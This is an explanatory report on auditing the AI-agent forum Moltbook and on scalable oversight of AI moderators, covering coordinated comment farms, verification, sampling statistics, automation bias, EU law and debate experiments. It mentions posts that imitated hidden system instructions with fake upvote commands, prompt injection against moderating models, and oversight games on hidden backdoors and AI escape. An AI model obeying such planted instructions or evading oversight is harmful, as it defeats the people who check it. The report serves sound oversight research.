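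Timing is more useful for showing that several accounts act together. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 percent of those in the first part of the data. Nearly all of the comments with a readable timestamp date from 5 February. There were 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, a median of 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment on the same posts so close together so often.

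The 32 percent is a share of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected, not of all comments on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 2.2 million comments in a single day between 4 and 6 February, so the farm's true share was probably much smaller. Li reports that the farm's share fell to 0.5 percent afterward. At about the same time, Li switched from collecting all comments to favoring popular posts, which the farm had mostly avoided, so the change in sampling may explain part of the fall.

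Li attributes the farm to one operator but notes that the comments were unusually varied, which might point to several. The similarity scores don't settle the question. Comments from two different accounts were about as alike (0.160) as two comments from the same account (0.157), as one would expect if a single program wrote for all four accounts. This may not matter much to a platform operator deciding whether to suspend the accounts, because the coordination is clear enough to act on even though nobody outside knows who was responsible.

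### The limits of public evidence

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no analysis of public data can settle whether an agent wrote a given post on its own. For any post that an agent did write on its own, an owner could have privately ordered the same text, in the same community, at the same time. The public record would be the same in both cases.

This rules out certainty, but it doesn't make both explanations equally likely. An observer who sees an agent discuss an event seconds after it happened can reasonably doubt that a person dictated the post, as the paper allows. Even then, the owner may have told the agent in advance to comment on any news of that kind. A slow reaction doesn't prove who was behind the post, because both people and agents can be slow.

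An observer can learn more from groups of accounts than from single posts. The same researchers scored accounts on signs such as karma, a verified email address and a link to an owner's X account, then compared the top 40 percent with the bottom 40 percent. The low-scoring accounts were much more likely to post only once, and those that kept posting did so at more even intervals. Some of the even timing that Li counts as autonomy may therefore come from throwaway scripts.

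The time of day when agents post also hints at human involvement, but only at the group level. In the site's first nine days, Zhang and colleagues found a clear daily rhythm and linked it to the time zones of the agents' owners. Over 78 days the rhythm was much flatter, and each hour of the day had between 3.5 and 5.3 percent of posts (an even spread would be 4.2 percent). People may have been more involved in the first week, when the site was new, but having owners spread around the world would also flatten the curve.

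Writing style can link a post to an account. A classifier in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) picked the right author 89.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 percent on Reddit. This might help an observer notice that someone else has taken over an account, but it doesn't identify the owner or show whether the owner wrote the agent's instructions.

### How many people are behind the agents?

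The exposed database listed 1.5 million registered agents and roughly 17,000 owners, which gives the most often quoted ratio, 88 agents per person. Wiz also found that the site neither limited registrations nor checked whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person with a script.

The average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because a few mass registrations like Gal Nagli's could account for a large share of the total. Many registered agents also never posted. In data covering the 55,932 agents that did, Li found 18,651 owner accounts on X, or about three agents per account if every agent had an owner on record. There could be fewer people than accounts, because one person can hold several. Of the owner accounts, 30.9 percent had no followers, and 6.7 percent had names in a pattern typical of automatic sign-ups.

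The 88 to 1 ratio indicates how easily someone could create agents on the site, while the 3 to 1 ratio is closer to how many agents each owner actually used. Even at 3 to 1, a researcher can't treat thousands of agreeing agents as thousands of independent opinions. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) therefore presents its findings as patterns on the site, not as clean evidence about independent agents.

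### What the public record contains

Most outside research depends on a few large collections of posts. One of the main ones comes from the Moltbook Observatory, a program that reads the site's public data without posting or voting. It requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes and refreshes agents' profiles every 15 minutes (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*). By 14 April 2026 it had stored 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments, along with scores, times and the X names of agents' owners. Anyone can download the archive, so researchers can check each other's results on the same data.

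The collection has gaps. The program could collect at most fifty posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day, which was enough for a typical day in March or April. On 9 February, agents published about 371,000 posts, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that the program caught fewer than a tenth of them. Comments are much less complete. Of the posts that the site listed as having comments, only 23.8 percent have even one in the archive. The archive also keeps only the latest version of each record, so the original text is lost when someone alters a post and the program fetches it again.

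To protect owners' privacy, the researchers withheld one table, the list of which agents follow which others, because it might reveal groups of agents that belong to the same person. An outside observer looking for Sybil accounts would want the list to find those groups.

Other information never reaches the public record at all.

| Not public | Question it could help answer | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
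| Agents' configuration files | Did the owner order this kind of post? | Agent owner |
| Private messages | Did the accounts coordinate out of sight? | Platform operator and the owners involved |
| Tool use | Did an agent run a command that it read in a post? | Agent owner |
| Identity of the language model | Does the behavior come from one company's model? | Agent owner and model company |
| Actions outside the platform | Did a post lead to a leaked file or a payment? | Agent owner and the other services involved |

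The missing records of tool use and outside actions limit any study of harm. Manik and Wang, who used an early copy of the archive, could see agents posting instructions but not whether any agent carried them out. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because its transactions are public. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in Moltbook's posts and comments and confirmed a transaction history for 3,529 of them. A payment to such an address doesn't show whether an agent or a person sent the money.

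Researchers can ask owners for some of the missing information, but few owners can be reached. Of the 30,076 regularly active agents in Lai and colleagues' study, 2,525 had enough data and an owner whom the researchers could identify through X. The researchers listed 100 agents for interviews, and 11 owners took part. All were men, and most worked in technology. Owners using agents to steal passwords would have had little reason to volunteer.

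### What verification proves

To claim an agent as its owner on Moltbook, a person posts from an X account. A successful claim shows that someone with access to that account accepted the agent at that moment. This gives Moltbook an account to contact and makes mass registration more laborious. It doesn't establish the person's real name or provide any evidence about who wrote later posts.

Verification also doesn't show who controls the agent now. An agent proves its identity to the site with a token, a long password that it sends with each request. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone who obtains the token can act as the agent. While the database was open, a stranger could have posted as any verified agent on the site.

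Digital signatures would be an improvement. An agent uses a secret key to attach a code to each post, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If Moltbook's agents had signed their posts, readers could have detected Wiz's change to a live post, because the altered text would no longer have matched its signature. But a signature is just as valid on a message that the owner dictated, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything.

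Since 25 February 2026, Moltbook has also required an agent to solve a mathematical puzzle before its post becomes public, a test meant to keep people out. Passing it doesn't show that an agent wrote the post, because a person can write the post and have a model solve the puzzle.

*Behind the Prompt* suggests that publishing agents' configuration files could partly resolve the question of who is behind a post. The files would show an owner's standing instructions, but not one-off messages to the agent. Owners would lose some privacy, and someone would have to check that each published file was the one the agent used.

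A platform operator has more evidence than outsiders do, including email addresses and login records, but it may not be enough. Digg, a relaunched site where people share and vote on links, closed in March 2026 after two months of public testing. In a letter quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed AI agents and other automated accounts. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own detection tools and outside vendors', yet it could no longer trust the site's votes and comments. This is the company's own explanation for a failed launch, and the letter gives no error rates for the detection tools. Digg has since returned as a site that collects AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

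## How can a few people check millions of moderation decisions?

An operator that can't tell who wrote a post can still judge what it says, but people can't read every post. In late February, Moltbook was receiving 31,629 posts a day. At 30 seconds each, reading one day's posts would take 264 hours, or a full day's work for 33 people, not counting comments.

Larger platforms have given most routine decisions to classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "spam" and "acceptable". Neumann, Turk and colleagues write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that people now mostly review edge cases and appeals, and label examples for training the software. One exception is X, which said in a 2024 report that it had automatically handled only 0.25 percent of posts flagged for hate speech, according to *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of moderators' well-being.

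Reviewers who see only the cases that software or users send them learn little about the other decisions. To find out how often those are wrong, someone has to check a sample of them.

### What gets lost when a rule becomes a prompt

A newer alternative to training a classifier is policy-as-prompt moderation. The operator writes its rules as an instruction to a general-purpose language model, and the model applies them to each post. The operator can then change a rule by editing a sentence, without retraining a model.

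Neumann and colleagues argue that this convenience has drawbacks. When people moderate, specialists draft a rule, moderators try it on real posts, and their disagreements show where it is unclear. Suppose a forum bans "financial spam" and an agent posts its own trading results every day. Two moderators who disagree about that post would probably ask what the rule was for. If a model labels the post instead, people may not notice that the rule's purpose was in question.

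The prompt is also less binding than a written rule appears to be. The model developer's instructions take priority over the forum's, and the post being moderated may contain a prompt injection. An operator therefore can't tell from reading the prompt how the model will apply it.

Communities that moderate themselves may lose expertise too, because volunteers who stop applying the rules stop learning how the rules work in practice. Some moderators may keep the model's prompt secret so that spammers can't design posts to get around it, but then members no longer know the exact rule they have to follow. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a removal.

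The paper is an argument based on earlier research and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. An operator could avoid some of the losses by publishing its prompt and sending unclear cases to people. The unpredictability is harder to avoid, and the operator can only find out how unpredictable the model is by checking its decisions on actual posts.

### Which decisions to check

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on the site. But small groups barely appear in it. A stratified sample solves this by dividing the decisions into groups, such as submolts, and drawing randomly from each. The overseer then weights each group's result by the group's size. Suppose 20 percent of posts break the rules in a submolt with 1 percent of the site's posts, and 1 percent do elsewhere. The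 site's rate is then about 1.2 percent, even if half the checked posts came from that submolt.

Both methods give a post that nobody reads the same weight as one at the top of the feed. In a view-weighted sample, a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are scams. If each scam gets 1,100 views and each of the other posts gets 100, scams make up 1 percent of posts but 10 percent of views.

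The image-sharing site Pinterest uses this second measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run there daily for over a year. It multiplies each item's views by a risk score from a classifier and selects items in proportion to the result. An item ten times as likely to be selected as another counts one-tenth as much in the estimate, so using the risk score to choose items doesn't bias the estimate.

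Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as same-sized samples weighted by views alone. But favoring high-risk items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the fourth power of the risk score made the uncertainty range almost three times as wide as using the score itself, because the few low-risk items in the sample then had very large weights in the estimate.

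Overseers should sample removed posts and kept posts separately. Suppose a site removes 10,000 of a million posts. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would include only about ten removals, too few to estimate the share of removals that were mistakes. The overseer should instead draw perhaps 1,000 removed posts and 1,000 kept ones. If 10 percent of the sampled removals and 0.5 percent of the sampled kept posts are wrong, the site has made about 5,950 mistakes in a million decisions. Its overall accuracy would be about 99.4 percent, even though about one in ten removals was wrong.

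Outside observers struggle to check removals because deleted posts usually disappear before they can read them. On Moltbook, however, anyone could look for mistaken flags in a random sample of the 131,657 spam-flagged posts in the crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues. The sample would miss posts that the site deleted before the crawler arrived, and weighting it by views would require the operator's logs.

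### How many clean items are enough?

If a share p of all items breaks the rules, the chance that n random items contain no violation is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np reaches about 3. An overseer who checks n random items and finds no violations can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

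If an overseer checks 1,000 items and finds no violations, the violation rate is therefore below 0.3 percent. At Moltbook's late-February posting rate, that could still mean up to 95 bad posts a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the overseer must check 30,000 items and find no violations. At 30 seconds each, this takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. A single violation in those 30,000 items raises the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

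The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every violation they see. If they miss half, 30,000 apparently clean items only show that the rate is below 2 in 10,000.

Even a very low rate may not be reassuring when one post can do great harm. If one dangerous prompt injection were among the 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, a random sample of 30,000 would have about a 2 percent chance of including it. Sampling is good for measuring common problems and checking whether they are getting worse, but an operator also needs a targeted search to find rare, severe ones.

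Pinterest samples 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, which is more than human reviewers can keep up with. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing 100,000 would take about 100 people. A language model labels the sample instead, and people check a random part of it. With samples this large, Pinterest can detect a weekly change of 5 to 6.5 percent in a policy's violation rate. This method depends on how well a model can review moderation decisions, and on correcting for its mistakes.

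### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable posts that it leaves alone. The flagged posts are a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

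true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10 percent of posts. The true rate of rule-breaking posts is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9 percent. Out of 1,000 posts, 59 break the rules and the classifier catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 acceptable posts, so nearly half its flags are wrong.

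Correcting a measured rate for errors sometimes barely changes it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in the instruction bundles that agents install, flagged 26.1 percent of skills as vulnerable. A check of 200 skills put sensitivity at 82.5 percent and specificity at 94.2 percent. The corrected rate was 26.5 percent, because the missed flaws and false alarms almost canceled out.

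When violations are rare, a large share of a classifier's flags are false alarms. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1 percent of cases. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable items, about half its flags are mistakes. Correcting the count for these mistakes then depends almost entirely on the classifier's exact specificity (the share of acceptable items it leaves unflagged), which is hard to measure. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which applied the method to police crash reports, warns that when only about one case in a thousand is a true positive, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect.

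The formula gives a negative answer when the flagged rate is lower than the rate expected from false alarms in a set with no real cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set the estimate to zero whenever this happened. Its classifier had a specificity of 96.8 percent, so the threshold was a flagged rate of 3.2 percent.

A classifier that misses most violations can make them seem rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known types of fault in a transaction system. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but because it missed so many types of fault, that result is almost no evidence of how many faults were there.

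The posts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity also have to resemble the ones being measured. A classifier tested on obvious scams will look more sensitive than it is on subtle ones. Pinterest therefore draws its human-checked items from the same weighted sample it uses for the estimate.

### Two estimates of harmful content on Moltbook

Two large studies of Moltbook show how much these details matter. *When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs, classed 1.48 percent of posts as malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 7.2 percent of posts and comments as malicious, almost five times the share.

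| | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items labeled | 228,684 posts | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments |
| Period (2026) | 28 January to 13 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Malicious | 1.48% | 7.2% |
| Manipulative | 12.88% | 17.3% |
| Toxic | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| All three | 18.28%, including 0.22% with no type assigned | 27.6% |
| Method | A language model applied written definitions | Software compared each item with posts labeled by people |
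| Human checks | About 400 posts, plus expert review of malicious flags | Two experts labeled the 44,376 comparison posts |

Both studies list scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse under "malicious", in almost the same words, so the definitions explain less of the gap than one might expect. 10a Labs also had a security expert look for signs of a technical threat, such as an attempt to steal a password, which may have led it to apply "malicious" more narrowly.

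The samples are very different. Comments make up 84 percent of Zerhoudi and colleagues' items, while 10a Labs labeled no comments. Neither study used a random sample of the whole site. 10a Labs' sample can't include every post from its seventeen days, because agents published more posts than it contains on 9 February alone. Zerhoudi and colleagues labeled a filtered set of about 30 percent of the posts they had collected. With so much token spam on the site, the rate depends heavily on how much of it a sample includes.

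False alarms could account for much of the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues' software turned each post or comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gave it the label of the nearest group of human-labeled posts. A harmless discussion of token prices could easily get numbers close to those of a token scam. The method classed 48 percent of items on economic topics as malicious, the highest share for any topic.

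Zerhoudi and colleagues report no sensitivity or specificity for these labels, so nobody can properly correct the 7.2 percent. With the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 from the earlier example, the true rate would be 2.6 percent. If the specificity were 0.98 instead, it would be 5.9 percent. The shares they give for each topic also add up to about 241,000 malicious items, or 9.6 percent, but they report a total of 179,136.

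Correcting 10a Labs' 1.48 percent with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 would give a negative rate, so its specificity must have been higher. This is plausible because an expert reviewed the flags. If the expert removed every false alarm and the model caught 90 percent of malicious posts, the true rate would be 1.6 percent. However, the company doesn't say how many flags the expert rejected, and one of the largest groups of "malicious" posts consists of predictions that civilization will collapse, which pose little technical threat.

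10a Labs checked for missed posts using a sample of only about 400. The sample came from all four categories, and the company used it to improve the model's instructions, so it was not an independent test. Even if all 400 posts had been labeled benign and were harmless, by the rule of three, up to 0.75 percent of the benign group could still be malicious. That is up to 1,400 posts, compared with the 3,378 that 10a Labs found.

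The true rate could be higher or lower than both figures, but they show that malicious posts were common enough for an active agent to encounter them regularly. Even 1 percent of a day's posts in late February would be more than 300.

A broader definition can raise the count greatly. Zhang and colleagues included anti-human rhetoric in their list of attacks, and their total for nine days was nearly five times 10a Labs' total for seventeen days.

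### Bursts of 5,000 posts a minute

A few accounts can produce a large share of what an audit measures. On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in a single minute, offering "Karma for Karma". Hackerclaw and a second account, thehackerman, made 7,179 posts that day in two campaigns. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably ran both accounts. Posts in the second campaign imitated hidden system instructions and contained fake commands to upvote and follow.

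Those posts make up 3 percent of 10a Labs' data and, if the classifier labeled all of them harmful, a sixth of the harmful posts it found. The pattern was similar later, when ten of the 30,528 authors in Zerhoudi and colleagues' labeled data produced 20.5 percent of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items.

Reading 4,999 posts would take one person almost 42 hours, but nearly identical posts need only one decision. An operator can group posts by text, have a person judge one from each group, and apply that decision to the rest of the group. Because the same text can be posted many times, an audit should report the share of accounts and of distinct texts that break the rules, as well as the share of posts.

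Bursts also make estimates less certain than they look, because a thousand copies of one message aren't a thousand independent observations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* dealt with a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole scientific papers instead of single comments about them. An audit of Moltbook could likewise resample whole accounts.

### Testing the reviewers

Every calculation so far depends on people recognizing a violation when they see one. Overseers can test this by adding planted items, posts whose correct labels experts have already determined, to the ordinary review queue without marking them. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted violations, the reviewer's sensitivity is about 90 percent.

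*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set", a collection of expert-labeled content that Pinterest uses to test both people and models. Pinterest measures agreement between reviewers separately from correctness. Low agreement suggests that the rule is unclear or the training is poor. High agreement with low correctness means that reviewers are making the same mistake, which an overseer would miss by only comparing them with each other. On adult content, language models did about as well as one non-expert reviewer, but worse than the experts.

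A golden set deliberately includes many rare and difficult cases. That makes it useful for comparing reviewers, but their error rates on it may not match their error rates on ordinary posts. On Moltbook, planted items should appear only in the review queue, because a planted prompt injection in the public feed could affect real agents.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Reviewers often see the software's verdict before they decide, and may accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

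Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to moderation, described in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short explanation, another saw AI arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Each person in the two AI groups received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another.

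| Share who chose the right law | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

A wrong suggestion did the most damage when it was close to the right answer. Showing both sides helped people resist it, but added about half a minute to each decision when the AI was right.

If the percentages are accurate, the single suggestion produces more correct decisions overall than the other design once the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time, though the difference between 86.7 and 82.0 percent could be chance. But the purpose of an audit is to find the cases where the software was wrong, and the single suggestion did much worse in those cases. The simplest precaution is to hide the software's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

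In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check supposed AI readings of emissions figures in company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules. Moderation mostly means applying rules, so the second figure is more worrying. If audit reviewers also caught only 31 percent of violations, finding none in 30,000 posts would show only that the violation rate is below about 1 in 3,100.

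In the experiment, people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected an AI reading rejected fewer readings. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they rejected fewer correct readings as well as fewer wrong ones. Everyone saw an AI reading, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without one.

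AI suggestions can also reduce human bias. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 50 people that moderators of disputes between shops and customers tended to favor the more powerful side. Suggestions presented as coming from an AI reduced most of these biases but made a few worse. The researchers had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgments, so the experiment shows that good advice can reduce bias, whether or not an AI produces it.

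Trained moderators may defer less than these volunteers. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, and the other studies of that kind also found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the clearest findings came from paid online workers with no stake in the result.

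### What appeals can and can't reveal

Appeals let reviewers find some wrongful removals with little effort, because the affected users do the searching. But appeals give a poor estimate of the total number of wrongful removals. Suppose a site removes 10,000 posts, receives 200 appeals and reverses 100 removals. Half the appeals succeeded, but the site only knows that at least 1 percent of its removals were wrong, because the 9,800 that nobody appealed could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

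For posts that stay up, user reports have the same weakness. Dobi and colleagues found that the violation rates in Pinterest's samples correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Agents are likely to make appeals even less informative. Few authors on Moltbook return to their own threads, so most agents would probably not notice a removal unless their checklist included looking for one. If it also included filing an appeal, thousands of agents could contest every removal automatically, and an operator would then need to sample the appeals too.

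### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives users and researchers some rights to information that operators might otherwise withhold. Larger platforms have greater duties under the act.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Accept reports of illegal content and give reasons for restrictions | All hosting services |
| Run a complaints system with human supervision | Online platforms, except small companies |
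| Assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers data | Platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Under Article 17, a service that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the affected user clear and specific reasons. It must cite the law or rule involved and say whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision. The article exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which would include a good deal of token spam. Schlicht said that his agent quietly limited abusive accounts. Those limits could require a notice if an account's owner were in the EU.

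Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform kept it, so complaints can reveal posts wrongly kept as well as posts wrongly removed. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make by automated means alone. The law doesn't specify how closely a person must review each complaint, so a platform might formally comply even if its reviewers routinely accept the software's verdict.

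Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from Article 20. Octane AI might have qualified when it ran Moltbook. Meta can't, because the EU's definition of a small company counts linked companies together.

Platforms covered by Article 20 must also send their statements of reasons to a public EU database. Researchers can use it to count removals and see how many were automated, but not to judge whether the removals were right, because it doesn't include the posts. It also has no record of posts that a platform wrongly kept. Any audit based on such records assumes that nobody has altered or left out entries.

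Article 40 is the most useful provision for outside observers. Very large platforms must give researchers access to public data, and approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society. Sekwenz and colleagues note that fines for very large platforms can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

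Moltbook is very unlikely to reach the threshold of 45 million users in Europe. The law counts people and companies as users, including people who only read, but lets platforms leave out bots. Moltbook could therefore exclude its agents, of which about 185,000 are active, and would need a very large human audience to qualify. Researchers have been able to study Moltbook because any program can request its public data, but Article 40 would not stop Meta from closing that access.

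## Can AI reviewers oversee AI moderators?

Pinterest's audits rely on a language model to label most of the sample. If an operator audits this way and its moderator is also a model, one AI system is checking another. This is useful only if the reviewing model catches mistakes that the moderator misses, and if a person can tell which is right when they disagree.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or people without help. An AI moderator can create the problem even without superhuman skill. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026)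 points out that supervision also falls behind when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work.

### Three ways to settle a disputed removal

Suppose an agent posts a guide to installing a weather skill, and the forum's AI moderator removes it as an attempt to steal passwords. The agent's owner appeals. The dispute is about one command, which copies a folder to an outside server. The owner calls this a backup, and the person handling the appeal can't read code.

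In critique, another model looks for flaws in the moderator's decision and explains them to the person. It might point out that the folder contains only weather data. The person can then check that one claim, perhaps by having someone run the command on a test machine, without having to understand the whole guide. But a person who doesn't check the claim is only choosing which model to trust. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems.

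In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. One might argue that the guide steals login tokens and the other that it is harmless. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If the folder contains login tokens, the model defending the guide has to explain why a weather backup needs them, and its opponent can attack each explanation.

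The judge has to follow and weigh the arguments, but doesn't have to analyze the code alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a person may not be able to distinguish the truth from a sophisticated lie, or may lose track of a long debate. It proposes a cooperative alternative, based on human mediation, in which the models try to resolve their disagreement.

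Escalation uses inexpensive checks to settle easy cases and passes hard ones upward. A small model might look at the guide first, then a panel of larger models, and a person only if the panel is split. This saves the person a great deal of time but leaves them with the most difficult cases. The person also never sees cases in which the small model was confident and wrong, so escalation depends on that model reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

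*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a detailed review process for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. The system accepts a contribution if no agent objects within a set time, such as three hours. An objection leads to a vote, and if the vote is unclear, an arbiter, also an agent, decides. If someone contests the arbiter's decision, the system freezes the item and refers it to a person.

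Treating silence as approval would work poorly on Moltbook, because posts arrive so fast that a scam could pass without any agent reading it.

### What the debate experiments found

Debate experiments have had mixed results, and much seems to depend on whether the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Early experiments used questions about long passages of text. In 2022, short debates failed to make judges more accurate. In 2023, when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that without this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

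In a disputed removal, the judge can read the post but usually can't see the agent's settings or logs. An agent could quote its own logs in a debate, which might help the judge, but the operator couldn't easily confirm that the quotation was genuine.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods on 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the technology, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

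Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. When a single model argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Accuracy after debate was still low. The percentages imply that about 53 of 92 people answered correctly, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time.

Confident answers were more often correct. In a larger sample that included people from the group experiments, 61.3 percent of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6 percent of answers met that threshold. An operator could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to another reviewer.

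AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human participants, although the paper's title could give the opposite impression. This comparison is unfair to the participants, because the researchers made sure that half of them started with a false belief.

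Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges that they had instructed to hold false beliefs. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges fell from 13.1 percent before the debate to 8.1 percent after it, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. An operator that writes a mistaken assumption into its moderator's prompt therefore can't count on a debate to correct it.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model attempted a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check.

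In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100. In one of those three, a simpler prompt halved the gain. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them.

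Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so one critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. A single critique is therefore a sensible starting point for the disputed guide. Before relying on it, an operator could use expert-labeled posts to test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic writes.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Moderation also raises questions that no computer can check, such as whether an agent's daily trading results count as spam. None of these experiments used real moderation decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents already in use.

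### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

A forum's moderator may be weaker than the agents it judges because of cost. The operator has to run the moderator on every post, which favors a small model, while an owner with one agent can afford the best model available.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much such a gap matters. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has rating G in some contest and the overseen model has rating H, then

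chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about one time in eleven.

A model's general ability may not match its skill at a particular kind of oversight. The researchers therefore had models play four games and compared their ratings in each game with their general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

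| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

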